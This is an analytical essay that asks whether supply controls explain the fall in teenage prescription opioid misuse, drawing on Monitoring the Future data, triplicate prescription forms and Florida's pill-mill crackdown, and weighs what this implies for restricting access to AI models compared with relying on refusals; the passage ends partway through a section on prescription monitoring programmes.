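# Supply and Demand Measures in the Decline of Prescription Opioid Misuse, and Their Lessons for Restricting Access to AI

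## The argument from opioid control to AI access, and its terms

Opioids are strong painkillers, related to morphine, that can also cause euphoria, addiction and fatal overdose. American doctors began to prescribe them far more freely in the 1990s. As prescriptions grew, so did misuse, which means taking a drug without one's own prescription or in a way the doctor didn't direct. Among high-school pupils, misuse of the best-known brands peaked between 2003 and 2005 and then fell steeply, even as overdose deaths among adults kept rising. If misuse fell because pills became harder to get, the decline may hold a lesson for artificial intelligence (AI). A common safeguard against misuse of AI is to train models to decline harmful requests. Another is to limit who can use a model.

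### Volkow's statement of December 2017

The official remark that best supports the supply reading appears in *Vaping popular among teens opioid misuse historic lows* (2017), published on 14 December 2017 by the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), a US government research agency. It announced the year's results from Monitoring the Future, a national survey of pupils in eighth, tenth and twelfth grade. Fewer teenagers were misusing opioid painkillers, and fewer thought them easy to get. NIDA's director, Nora Volkow, said both declines "may reflect recent public health initiatives to discourage opioid misuse". Perceived availability, the share of respondents who say a drug would be easy to get, had dropped by about a third among twelfth graders since 2010.

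Volkow's sentence combines two possible explanations. Campaigns may have persuaded teenagers, or their parents, that the pills were dangerous, or doctors and regulators may have reduced the supply, leaving teenagers fewer pills to take. Volkow presented the changes in misuse and availability as two results of the same initiatives, and she did not say that one caused the other. "To discourage" suggests persuasion, but "public health initiatives" could include limits on prescribing. The fall in misuse could also have lowered perceived availability. Perceived availability is an opinion, and teenagers whose friends have stopped sharing pills may well think them hard to get even if many homes still have them.

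Volkow was less guarded and less ambiguous in a blog post published the same day on the website of NIDA (2017). She attributed the decline to "the success of public education and prevention initiatives" and did not mention availability. She also wanted researchers to look at other possible causes of falling drug use, such as video games and social media. Her colleague Wilson Compton credited families and communities, in remarks that appeared in the Washington Examiner's *Teen opioid use appears to decline despite increases in drug-related deaths* (2017). The scientists who run the survey were more cautious than either official. In the University of Michigan's *National adolescent drug trends in 2017* (2017), they reported a decade-long decline in opioid misuse without naming a cause, although in the same release they linked a rise in marijuana use to teenagers seeing less risk in the drug.

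### The pills and the route they take

OxyContin is a brand of extended-release tablet that releases the opioid oxycodone over hours. Purdue Pharma introduced it in 1996 for chronic pain. Each tablet held a large amount of oxycodone, and the extended-release mechanism was easy to defeat. Crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once, to swallow, inhale or inject, according to the US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts to Control* (2019). Vicodin combines the opioid hydrocodone with the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). Pharmacies also sell hydrocodone under other names.

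Oxycodone and hydrocodone move through a closed system of distribution, which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) polices under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. Each year the Food and Drug Administration estimates medical need, and the DEA uses that estimate to set an aggregate production quota, the most of each drug that all manufacturers together may make. The DEA then allots shares of the quota to the firms that make the raw drug and to those that turn it into tablets. Distributors buy the tablets and ship them to pharmacies. Manufacturers and distributors must report their transactions in these drugs, and any suspicious orders, to the DEA. A doctor or dentist writes a prescription, a pharmacist fills it, and the patient takes the bottle home.

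Every business and practitioner on this route must register with the DEA, but patients do not have to, so the closed system ends at the pharmacy counter. Registration involves real checks, though some are thin. DEA staff look up a new applicant's state licence, Social Security number and background. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026) found that a computer had approved about 1.5 million renewals over three years without human review. The DEA had fewer than 700 investigators for more than 1.9 million practitioners, and mostly waited for complaints.

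Diversion occurs when a legally supplied good reaches people it was not meant for, and it can happen at any point in the supply chain. Employees steal from factories, warehouses and pharmacies. Patients forge prescriptions or visit several doctors until one prescribes ("doctor shopping"). Some clinics, known as pill mills, hand out large amounts with no legitimate medical purpose. Much diversion also happens at home, after prescribers and pharmacists have followed the rules. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) asked people aged 12 or older who had misused pain relievers in 2024 where they got the one they misused most recently. About 42 percent got it from a friend or relative, usually for free, and only about 8 percent from a dealer or other stranger. These figures mostly reflect adults, so the pattern among teenagers may differ.

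The DEA's definition of diversion is narrower, covering drugs sold or exchanged on the illegitimate market. For 2026 the agency estimates diversion at 0.53 percent for hydrocodone and 0.69 percent for oxycodone, according to Pain News Network's *Illicit Use of Rx Opioids Down Significantly*. These estimates are probably low, because registrants have no record of pills that one relative gives another. People can also misuse opioids without any diversion. About another 40 percent of SAMHSA's respondents got the drug on a prescription from a single doctor, and many of them were presumably the intended patients, taking it in a way the doctor had not prescribed.

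### Supply, demand and harm

Drug-policy analysts sort measures by what each one acts on, and the National Academies' *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), a review by an expert committee, does the same.

Supply reduction makes a good harder to obtain. In one apparently clear example, Michigan stopped pharmacies from selling paregoric, an opium tincture, without a prescription in April 1964. Paregoric-related arrests in Detroit fell from 713 in 1963 to 10 in 1965, though arrests are only a rough guide to use because they also depend on what the police are looking for. Demand-side measures make people want or need the good less. Addiction treatment is one such measure, since a patient who recovers wants fewer pills, however many are in circulation. Harm reduction is meant to make the use that continues less deadly, for instance by giving out naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses.

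Abuse-deterrent formulations, versions of a drug that are physically harder to misuse, fit this scheme awkwardly. One example is the OxyContin tablet that resists crushing and turns to gel in water. The National Academies committee classifies these formulations as a supply measure, but they change the product itself. The manufacturer still sells the new tablet to the same patients, and nobody has to show any further entitlement to get it.

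### The corresponding terms for AI

Misuse of an AI system means using it to cause unlawful or serious harm, such as fraud or an attack on a computer network.

A refusal occurs when a model declines to answer a harmful request, whoever makes it. Developers can train the model to refuse or add a filter, a separate program that screens requests and answers. Both safeguards work only after the user has reached the model, and they have to detect harm mainly from the text, so a chemistry teacher and a poisoner who type the same question will tend to get the same reply.

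An access restriction limits who may use a model or one of its capabilities, and is set before any request is made. For example, a provider might offer a model that is good at finding software flaws only to security firms it has vetted. Some AI companies already run such programmes. They usually rely on identity verification, which means checking who customers are and what they do before giving them access, as banks do under "know your customer" rules.

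How far either safeguard can reach depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. Because users never hold the model itself, the provider can keep records, close an account or withdraw the model. Some developers instead release open weights, publishing the numbers that determine a model's behaviour for anyone to download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model in private or alter it. Further training can remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

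### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument from opioids to AI runs as follows.

1. Misuse of prescription opioids fell.
2. Reduced supply caused much of the fall.
3. Total harm fell, and not only misuse of the named drugs.
4. Restricting access to AI is the same kind of measure as restricting the supply of opioids.
5. The conditions that made the measure work for opioids hold for AI.

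Therefore, developers and governments should restrict access to dangerous AI capabilities at the point of supply, and should not rely on refusal alone.

If a premise fails, the conclusion loses this support but could still be true for other reasons. The argument also has no premise about the harm that reducing supply does to legitimate users. Many commenters on the DEA's quotas for 2026 blamed cuts in the oxycodone quota for pharmacies running out of medication (summarised in Federal Register, 2026). Anyone who draws the conclusion has to believe that, in both medicine and AI, the misuse prevented outweighs the legitimate use lost.

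**Misuse fell.** A flaw in the survey would undermine this premise only if it distorted the trend. Monitoring the Future reaches only pupils who attend school, and Volkow pointed out in her blog post that drug use is likely to be higher among dropouts. She added that this was as true in 2004 as in 2017. A constant gap makes every year's figure too low but does not change the trend. A critic would need to show that the gap had widened, that pupils had become less honest, or that they had moved to pills the survey did not name. The survey's broader question about all "narcotics other than heroin" gives some protection against the last of these.

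**Reduced supply caused much of the fall.** This is false if most of the teenagers would have given up the pills anyway. The National Academies committee warns that a simple before-and-after comparison overstates a policy's effect, because governments tend to act when a problem is at its worst and a slow-moving policy may take effect only after the problem has lost momentum. According to NIDA, rates of cocaine use, daily smoking and binge drinking among twelfth graders in 2017 were also well below their earlier peaks. Some general change in teenage life might therefore explain much of the opioid decline too.

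The timing also fits the argument poorly. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found in 2019 that the DEA's oxycodone quota for 2013 was more than four times the quota for 2002. The DEA made no significant cut until 2017. The legal limit on production was therefore rising for much of the period in which teenage misuse of OxyContin was falling. A defender of the argument can reply that the quota is only one of several controls, and that pills may have become scarcer for teenagers even as factories made more of them, but would need separate evidence to show this.

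**Total harm fell.** The main threat to this premise is substitution, which means moving to another product or supplier when the first becomes harder to get or use. People who lose access to pills may turn to heroin, which is more dangerous. The University of Michigan's *Teen use of any illicit drug other than marijuana at new low* reports that the survey team saw no sign of this among pupils still in school, though they thought it had apparently happened in other populations. Evidence that cutting the supply of pills caused at least as many deaths as it prevented would undermine the premise. Rising deaths among adults would not be enough. The National Academies committee notes that opioid addiction lasts 10 to 20 years on average, so deaths in any one year depend mostly on how many people are already addicted, and a measure that prevents new cases may take years to reduce deaths.

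**Restricting AI access is the same kind of measure.** The crush-resistant tablet is a problem for this premise. A pill that anyone with a prescription can get but few can misuse looks a lot like a model that anyone can use but that declines harmful requests. If reformulation turned out to account for most of the success of opioid supply reduction, that success would be evidence for something close to refusal, and only weak evidence for access restriction.

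The two kinds of misuse also differ in purpose. Seven in ten people who misused pain relievers in 2024 told SAMHSA that they did so mainly to relieve physical pain, and the person most at risk was usually the one taking the drug. Someone who plans a fraud or a cyberattack means to harm others, and will perhaps try harder to get round an obstacle than a sixteen-year-old who can't find a pill. The gatekeepers' incentives differ too. A prescriber is separate from the manufacturer and can lose their licence, whereas an AI company that vets its own customers earns money by admitting them.

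**The conditions hold for AI.** Which conditions mattered for opioids is open to dispute, but some candidates are plain. A limited number of licensed factories make the pills, each pill can be used only once, and a doctor can form some view of whether a patient needs it. A hosted model might meet the first condition better than oxycodone does, because its provider both makes and dispenses it, and every use passes through the provider's computers. Customers could still divert it by sharing an account or passing on what the model produces. With open weights, one download can supply any number of further copies, and no quota limits them. The premise could therefore be true of hosted models but false of open weights. It could also fail for a hosted model with perfect controls if users can switch to an open-weights model of similar ability.

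## How far misuse of OxyContin and hydrocodone fell

Teenage misuse of both drugs fell a long way and has stayed low. The share of American twelfth graders who said they had taken Vicodin without a doctor's orders in the past year fell from 10.5 percent in 2003 to 2.0 percent in 2017 and 0.7 percent in 2025. OxyContin misuse fell from 5.5 percent in 2005 to 2.7 percent in 2017 and 1.0 percent in 2025. The first premise, that misuse fell, is therefore fairly safe for teenagers. But most of the decline came after 2009, later than a comparison with the mid-2000s suggests, and this timing affects which causes are plausible.

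### How Monitoring the Future counts misuse

*National Survey Results on Drug Use, 1975–2025* (Miech, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes how University of Michigan researchers draw a separate national sample for each of the three grades every spring. They sort schools in the 48 contiguous states into 70 groups by region, size and setting (rural, suburban or urban), and randomly pick up to six schools from each group. They usually survey the whole grade at a school, or a random part of it, and weight the answers to correct for pupils' unequal chances of selection. When a school refuses, they replace it with a similar one nearby. From 2022 to 2025, pupils in replacement schools reported almost the same rates of drinking, cannabis use and vaping as pupils in the schools first chosen.

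Pupils answer during a class period, on paper until 2019 and now on their own devices. Teachers stay in the room, but the researchers ask them not to walk around. To fit the survey into one lesson, the researchers split the questions across six versions of the twelfth-grade questionnaire, and only three ask about OxyContin and Vicodin. The sample has also shrunk, from 15,200 twelfth graders in 2003 to 7,209 in 2025. The figures for single brands therefore vary from year to year. OxyContin misuse was 2.4 percent in 2020, 0.9 percent in 2021, 1.9 percent in 2022 and 0.6 percent in 2023. A one-point change from one year to the next means little, but sampling error of that size can't explain an eight-point fall over a decade.

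Pupils are asked whether they took a drug on their own, without a doctor telling them to. This is a little narrower than misuse as defined earlier, because a pupil who takes a double dose from their own prescription might reasonably answer no.

### A decline that began around 2010

The yearly figures below are for twelfth graders and come from Miech, Patrick and colleagues (2026), *National Survey Results on Drug Use, 1975–2025*, the full edition of the same report. The first four columns of figures give the percentage who used the drug in the past year without a doctor's orders. The last gives perceived availability, measured as the percentage who answered "fairly easy" or "very easy".

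| Year | Vicodin | OxyContin | Prescription opioids in general | Heroin | Opioids easy to get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 39.3* |
| 2005 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 0.8 | 39.2* |
| 2009 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 36.1* |
| 2010 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 0.9 | 54.2 |
| 2013 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 46.5 |
| 2017 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| 2021 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 18.7 |
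| 2023 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 17.1 |
| 2025 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0* | 0.9 | 14.2* |

*An asterisk marks a figure from a differently worded question, which is not directly comparable with the unmarked figures in its column.*

Misuse of Vicodin fell by about four fifths from its peak to 2017, and misuse of OxyContin fell by half. Misuse of prescription opioids in general peaked at 9.5 percent in 2004 and had fallen by more than half by 2017.

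Miech and colleagues date the sharp declines from around 2010, later than the peaks suggest. Vicodin misuse was as common in 2009 as in 2002, OxyContin misuse was still close to its peak in 2010, and the general figure stayed between 9.0 and 9.5 percent from 2002 to 2009. Among tenth graders, misuse of both brands did not peak until 2009, at 8.1 percent for Vicodin and 5.1 percent for OxyContin.

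Misuse was flat for most of the 2000s and fell only later, which weakens the objection that the DEA was raising its oxycodone quota. The objection still partly holds, because the general figure for misuse had already fallen by more than half when the DEA cut the quota in 2017.

Misuse of Vicodin also fell faster than misuse of OxyContin. In 2009 about twice as many twelfth graders had misused Vicodin as OxyContin, but by 2016 fewer had misused Vicodin (2.9 percent) than OxyContin (3.4 percent). Some accounts of the 2017 survey give 2.9 percent as that year's Vicodin figure, but it is the 2016 figure. The introduction of the crush-resistant OxyContin tablet does not by itself explain why misuse fell further for Vicodin, which was not part of the redesign.

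Reported misuse of Vicodin may have fallen partly because the brand name became less common. A pupil who took an unbranded hydrocodone tablet from a relative's bottle may not have thought of it as Vicodin. The general question, which asked about "narcotics other than heroin", helps here, but some pupils probably did not think of Vicodin as a narcotic, even though the question listed it as an example. In 2003 more pupils reported misusing Vicodin than reported misusing any prescription opioid, which is impossible if everyone understood both questions. The general series is therefore better evidence of the trend than of the true total.

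Among twelfth graders, misuse of prescription opioids fell by 52 percent between 2010 and 2017, while misuse of sedatives fell by 40 percent and misuse of tranquillisers by 16 percent. A general loss of interest in pills therefore does not seem to account for the whole decline in opioid misuse. Pupils also do not appear to have switched to heroin, since heroin use fell from 0.9 to 0.4 percent over the same period.

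### Pills became harder to get, in pupils' opinion

Perceived availability fell by about a third between 2010 and 2017. The 2017 figure is almost the same as the 2009 figure, but the two are not comparable because the question changed in 2010. The researchers replaced its examples, methadone and opium, with Vicodin, OxyContin and Percocet (a brand of oxycodone with acetaminophen), and the share of teenagers answering "easy" jumped by 18 points in a year. The new wording caused this jump, not a greater supply of pills, since few teenagers ever came across the drugs named in the old question.

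There is no good measure from before 2010 of how easily pupils thought they could get OxyContin or Vicodin. Perceived availability and misuse fell together from then on, but nobody can check whether perceived availability started to fall first, which would have supported the supply explanation.

Twelfth graders also came to see other drugs as harder to get. From 2010 to 2017, the share who thought a drug was easy to get fell by 23 percent for cocaine, 21 percent for heroin and 36 percent for sedatives. The drop for sedatives was slightly larger than the drop for opioids, and controls aimed at opioids can't directly explain it. Doctors may have become more careful about prescribing other pills too, or teenagers who spend less time around drug use may come to think all drugs are hard to find.

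The fall has continued, to 14.2 percent in 2025. Some of the recent drop may come from the move to electronic questionnaires. Miech and colleagues do not directly compare answers about attitudes and beliefs from after 2020 with earlier ones, but they are more confident about the figures for drug use. When they randomly assigned schools to paper or tablets in 2019, reported use did not differ significantly between the two groups.

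### Fewer pills from friends

Sean McCabe and colleagues used the same survey to study where twelfth graders got their pills. The University of Michigan's *Last decade saw big decrease in teens who used commonly prescribed* summarises their research letter, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2024. The researchers combined opioids, stimulants such as Adderall, and benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety. Between 2009 and 2022, the share of twelfth graders who had misused any of these drugs in the past year fell from 11 to 2 percent, and the share who had ever taken one for medical reasons fell from 24 to 16 percent.

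The sources changed as well. In 2009, pupils who misused these drugs most often got them from friends. By 2022 the most common source was the pupil's own prescription, which 37 percent named. The percentages who had been given pills by friends, or had bought pills from them, both fell by more than half. Among those who misused the drugs, the share with more than one source dropped from 56 to 29 percent. And 49 percent of pupils thought it would be impossible to get such drugs for misuse, up from 36 percent. (The university's summary also lists a decline in the "perceived difficulty" of getting the drugs, which contradicts that figure and is presumably a slip.)

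These results fit the supply explanation, because fewer medical users should mean fewer leftover pills to pass on. But as with perceived availability, they would look much the same if demand had fallen first. The share of pupils misusing these drugs who got them from their own prescription rose, but the total number of misusers fell sharply, so the number misusing their own medicine may not have grown.

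McCabe and colleagues did not report opioids separately, so their figures don't measure opioid misuse alone. The figures also can't simply be added to the yearly series. Miech and colleagues put stimulant misuse alone at 2.8 percent in 2022, which is higher than McCabe's figure for all three classes together, so the two teams must have counted differently.

Most of the decline in opioid misuse came before the pandemic. Misuse fell from 9.2 percent in 2009 to 2.1 percent in early 2020, when the survey stopped just before schools closed. It halved again by 2021 and has stayed low since schools reopened. McCabe told the university that school closures accounted for the largest changes, because pupils had fewer chances to give or sell pills to each other. That may be right for the three drug classes combined.

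McCabe's co-author Philip Veliz offered two other explanations: changes in prescribing, especially of opioids, and closer supervision of medicines by parents. The letter did not test either explanation.

### The new wording of 2024 and the rise in 2025

In 2024 the researchers reworded the general question, replacing "narcotics other than heroin" with "prescription opioid medications" and giving a shorter, more familiar list of examples. They gave the new version to a random half of the pupils and the old version to the rest. Among twelfth graders, 1.6 percent reported past-year misuse on the new version and 0.6 percent on the old, so the old wording evidently missed more than half of the pupils the new wording would have identified.

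The brand questions, which the researchers did not rewrite in 2024, show large falls by 2017. They are strong evidence that misuse fell up to that year, which the old question cannot establish alone given this result. If the old question missed nobody in 2004 but missed the same share of cases in 2017 as in 2024, the true figure for 2017 would be about 11 percent instead of 4.2, and there would have been no fall by then. The comparison over the full period is more secure. Misuse fell by nearly four fifths from the old question's peak of 9.5 percent to the new question's 2.0 percent in 2025, and the change of wording makes that an underestimate.

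Wording may also explain part of a large gap between two national surveys. In the 2019 Youth Risk Behavior Survey, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 7.2 percent of high-school pupils had misused a prescription opioid in the past 30 days, according to the CDC's *Prescription Opioid Misuse and Use of Alcohol and Other Substances*. Monitoring the Future's figure for twelfth graders that year was 1.0 percent. The CDC's survey covers more grades, but that can hardly explain a sevenfold difference. A single year's figure can't contradict a trend, but it does suggest that the true level of misuse could be several times Monitoring the Future's estimate.

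In 2025, past-month misuse of prescription opioids among twelfth graders rose from 0.5 to 0.8 percent, a statistically significant increase, with the new question wording used in both years. Past-year misuse rose from 1.6 to 2.0 percent, which could be chance. The share who had ever misused the drugs edged down, and misuse of OxyContin and Vicodin did not rise. Subtracting the percentage point that the new wording adds puts past-year misuse in 2025 at about 1.0 percent, the same as in 2023. The increases look more like noise around a very low level than the start of a reversal, though another year or two of data would make this clearer. Perceived availability fell significantly in the same year, so for once misuse and availability moved in opposite directions.

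The rise in heroin use is harder to dismiss. Past-year use rose from 0.2 to 0.9 percent among twelfth graders, from 0.1 to 0.5 percent among tenth graders and from 0.2 to 0.5 percent among eighth graders, and all three increases were significant. In NIDA's *Reported use of most drugs remains low among U.S. teens*, Richard Miech, who leads the survey, said that heroin and cocaine use warranted close monitoring but were "leagues below what they were decades ago". This is too reassuring about heroin use among twelfth graders, which was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2005 and more than half the record of 1.5 percent, set in 2000.

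Part of the increase could come from a change in the questionnaire. Until 2024 the researchers asked about heroin use over a lifetime, the past year and the past month, and they discarded the responses of pupils who contradicted themselves too often on such sets of questions. In 2025 they asked only about the past year for heroin, cocaine, LSD and crystal methamphetamine, and reported use of the other three drugs also rose significantly among twelfth graders that year. With fewer answers to cross-check, the researchers may have missed more careless or joking responses, and a few dozen of those would be enough to move a figure this small. This explanation is only a guess, and even if it is right, heroin use may also have risen.

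### What the survey misses

Non-response grew too little to explain the decline, even though most of it comes from absent pupils, and pupils who are often absent use more drugs than others. In 2004, 82 of every 100 sampled twelfth graders completed the survey, and about eight reported misusing an opioid. In 2017, 79 completed it, and about three reported misuse. Even if all three additional non-respondents had misused opioids, the count would still have fallen from about eight to about six.

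Dropouts are harder to adjust for because the researchers never sample them. Miech and colleagues publish estimates adjusted for absentees and dropouts, but only for cannabis, cocaine, alcohol and illicit drugs as a whole, so the size of the correction for opioids is unknown.

Pupils may also lie or misremember. Their reports about friends are a good check, because they don't name the friends and have less reason to protect them. The share of twelfth graders who said at least one friend took opioids fell from 36.3 percent in 2010 to 18.4 percent in 2017, and to 4.1 percent in 2025. The drop by 2017 was about half, very close to the drop in pupils' reports of their own use. If pupils had merely become more secretive about themselves, the use they reported for themselves would probably have fallen more than the use they reported among friends.

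When the researchers followed former twelfth graders into adulthood, people took back earlier reports of prescription drug use more often than reports of illegal drug use. Some had probably misunderstood which drugs the question covered. The researchers suspect that pupils slightly underreport their use of most drugs, but acknowledge that pupils could overreport their use of prescription drugs.

The survey's largest limitation is that it counts the people who misuse a drug rather than measuring the harm that results. A pupil who took one tablet at a party counts the same in the past-year figure as one who takes several a day. Past-month misuse, a somewhat better guide to regular use, fell at a similar rate, from 4.3 percent in 2004 to 1.6 percent in 2017, so the decline was not confined to people who tried a pill once. But the survey leaves out adults, who make up most of those who misuse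 pain relievers and whose overdose deaths were still rising. It also can't show what was in the pill. Fewer than 1 percent of pupils in each grade reported using fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, in 2025, but only those who knew they had taken it could report it. Dealers now sell counterfeit tablets that contain fentanyl. A teenager who takes one believing it to be oxycodone will report misusing a prescription opioid, and the survey misses those who die.

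## Restricting prescription opioids at the point of supply

American pharmacies now dispense far fewer opioids than they did in 2012, but the drop began too late to explain the first years of the decline in teenage misuse. Prescriptions rose from 2006 to a peak of 255 million in 2012, or 81.3 for every 100 people, according to CDC data in PolicyMap's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Opioid Overdose Prevention*. CDC's *Opioid Dispensing Rate Maps* (2024) shows that the rate fell to 46.8 by 2019 and to 35.4 by 2024, which is 56 percent below the peak.

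Monitoring the Future's spring 2013 survey covered the previous twelve months, most of which were in 2012, the year prescriptions peaked. Vicodin misuse among twelfth graders had already fallen by almost half since 2009, even though prescriptions had still been rising.

The national rate may not reflect a change in where the pills went. It covers only prescriptions filled at retail pharmacies, not those filled by mail order or any tablets doctors sell from their offices. It also counts a prescription for ten tablets the same as one for ninety. Closing a few reckless clinics might have made pills scarcer for teenagers without changing the national rate much.

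### Prescription forms that predated OxyContin

The best evidence that limits on supply can prevent harm comes from five states that already had strict rules when Purdue launched OxyContin in January 1996. The Controlled Substances Act places OxyContin in Schedule II, the strictest category for drugs that doctors may prescribe. In California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas, doctors had to write Schedule II prescriptions on a state-issued triplicate form. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another, and the third went to a state agency that looked for irregular prescribing.

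Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. In 2001 only 57.6 percent of California's doctors requested the forms, which left the rest unable to prescribe Schedule II opioids. Purdue's market researchers held focus groups in 1995, before OxyContin's launch, and advised the company that the drug "should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states". Alpert, Evans and colleagues obtained this advice from court files and used the forms to estimate OxyContin's effect on overdose deaths (*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, 2021; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2022).

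They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the death rate after 1996 in states without the forms and subtracts the change over the same years in states with them. This cancels out lasting differences between the states and national trends that affect both groups equally. The method is valid only if death rates in the two groups would have moved in parallel without OxyContin. They did so before 1996, when the states with the forms had the higher overdose rate.

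In 2000, manufacturers and distributors shipped more than two and a half times as much OxyContin per person to the other states as to the triplicate states. Shipments of hydrocodone were nearly identical in the two groups, and most hydrocodone products were then in Schedule III, which the forms did not cover. If people in the five triplicate states had wanted fewer opioids, or if their doctors had been more cautious in general, hydrocodone shipments should have been lower there too. In a national survey of people aged 12 or older from 2004 to 2013, OxyContin misuse was also much more common in the states without forms, while misuse of other pain relievers hardly differed.

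The gap in deaths opened slowly and kept growing. The table gives the estimates of Alpert and colleagues for all drug overdoses.

| Period | Extra deaths a year per 100,000 people in states without the forms | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

They calculate that the other states would have had 34 percent fewer overdose deaths from 1996 to 2017 if they had been triplicate states at the launch.

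One group has only five states, so the difference could be due to chance, but no other combination of five states had such slow growth in deaths in all three periods. Four of the five are among the largest states, so Alpert and colleagues compared those four with other large states (Florida, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan), and the estimated effect grew. Suicides and alcohol-related liver deaths did not follow the same pattern, which makes general economic or social decline an unlikely explanation.

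It is less clear that the forms themselves protected anyone for long. All five states had dropped them by 2004, yet the gap in deaths continued to widen. Indiana and Michigan had also used triplicate forms but abandoned them in 1994, and in 1995 their doctors still prescribed about as little oxycodone as doctors in the five triplicate states. After the launch, though, overdose deaths in Indiana and Michigan grew just as they did in states that had never had the forms.

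Alpert and colleagues conclude that marketing was the main cause. Purdue sent its sales representatives to the doctors who already prescribed the most, so states that started with few OxyContin prescriptions continued to get less marketing. Even in 2013–2016, drug-company payments to doctors for promoting OxyContin were 44 to 71 percent higher per person in the states without forms. On this account, the forms worked mostly by making a state unattractive to Purdue. The supply restriction had a real effect, but partly through demand, because sales visits are meant to make doctors want to prescribe.

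The economist Robert Kaestner, in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined* (2023), rejects most of this and calls the evidence "largely uninformative" about OxyContin's role. He accepts that OxyContin caused some share of the deaths, but only as part of a broad rise in all prescription opioids between 1991 and 2012. His objection is strongest against the boldest estimate by Alpert and colleagues, that OxyContin explains 79 percent of the rise in the overdose death rate since 1996, because they had to extend a comparison between states to a hypothetical country without OxyContin. It is weaker against their finding on supply, since a broad rise in opioids does not easily explain why hydrocodone shipments were equal between the states compared while OxyContin shipments differed so much.

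The estimate for 2001–2010 is also more reliable than the one for 2011–2017. Most of the later gap consists of heroin and fentanyl deaths, and illegal drugs spread unevenly across the country for unrelated reasons. However, when Alpert and colleagues allowed for separate trends in each region, the results barely changed.

California and New York, two of the five triplicate states, still had two of the four lowest dispensing rates in the country in 2024, at 22.4 and 24.1 prescriptions per 100 people, compared with 68.8 in Arkansas. New Jersey, which was not a triplicate state, had a rate of 23.7, so states can reach a low rate in other ways.

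### Restricting a drug that people already take

In the triplicate states, fewer people started on OxyContin, and the state did not have to take the drug away from anyone. Later measures applied to a market with millions of existing patients. Many were physically dependent, meaning they would fall ill if they stopped suddenly, and others were addicted. A late restriction can still prevent new cases, but it also forces people who already take the drug to cut down, stop or find another source, any of which can be dangerous.

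The triplicate study can't show how much of the difference is due to timing, because no state in it introduced the same forms ten years late, and the measures that states adopted later were of other kinds. Alpert and colleagues did observe that Indiana and Michigan gained no lasting protection from triplicate rules that ended two years before OxyContin's launch.

### Florida's pill mills

In 2010, 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone directly from their offices worked in Florida. *Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes* (Johnson, Paulozzi and colleagues, 2014) describes the response. Pain clinics had to register from January 2010. The DEA and local police began investigating clinics in February 2010 and carried out statewide raids a year later. In July 2011 the legislature banned doctors from dispensing Schedule II and III drugs from their offices,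 and in September pharmacies had to start reporting to a new prescription database. By 2013 about 250 clinics had closed, and none of the high-volume dispensers remained.

Oxycodone deaths in Florida fell from 1,516 in 2010 to 735 in 2012, and overdose deaths from all drugs fell from 3,201 to 2,666. Some people probably switched drugs. Heroin deaths rose from 48 to 108, and deaths involving morphine and hydromorphone, another strong opioid, also rose. These increases were much smaller than the fall in oxycodone deaths, at least through 2012.

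Johnson and colleagues had no comparison state, and the crush-resistant OxyContin tablet arrived during the same period, in late 2010. They reply that most of the decline came after 2011. A wider trend is harder to rule out, because according to *Dynamic Changes in the Distribution of Hydrocodone and Oxycodone in Florida*, shipments of the two drugs began to fall at the same time in Delaware, Maryland and Virginia, even though those states set up their own databases in different years (2012, 2018 and 2003, respectively).

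A study with a comparison state found much smaller effects. Lainie Rutkow and colleagues compared pharmacy records in Florida and Georgia from July 2010 to September 2012. According to Temple University (2015), they found that Florida's laws reduced opioid prescriptions by about 1.4 percent, total volume by 2.5 percent and the dose per transaction by 5.6 percent. The reductions occurred only among the doctors who prescribed the most opioids and the patients who used the most. The physician Darius Rastegar, in *Prescription Monitoring Program and “Pill Mill” Laws Have Had Modest Effects*, thought this unsurprising, because most diverted opioids do not come from pill mills. People who divert their pills generally get them from a single prescriber.

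These small effects on prescriptions are compatible with a large effect on deaths. Pharmacy records omit tablets that doctors handed over in clinics, so Rutkow and colleagues could not count the supply that Florida shut down. The prescribing data that Johnson and colleagues used have the same gap. In those data, pharmacy prescriptions for oxycodone fell by 24 percent, while the oxycodone death rate fell by 52 percent. Closing the clinics may have removed a large share of the most dangerous supply but only a small share of all opioids. A later study of pain-clinic laws, summarised by Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, also concluded that such laws can reduce high-risk prescribing with less effect on legitimate pain care.

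### Optional and compulsory checks on patients

A prescription drug monitoring program is a state database of the controlled drugs each patient has received. A doctor who looks up a new patient and finds six other prescribers can refuse to write another prescription. Nearly every state had such a database by 2013, but many doctors didn't use it. In Florida, fewer than one in ten had created a login after the database's first year. New York made checking compulsory in 2013, and daily searches rose from under 400 to more than 40,000.

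Buchmueller and Carey (2017; journal version 2018), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, tested whether requiring doctors to check a prescription database made a difference to opioid use in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and some disabled people. They analysed claims from a random 5 percent of patients with Medicare drug coverage from 2007 to 2013, about 950,000 people in each half-year, again using difference-in-differences. During that period, 17 states introduced a database that doctors could choose to use, and ten states made checking compulsory in at least some circumstances.

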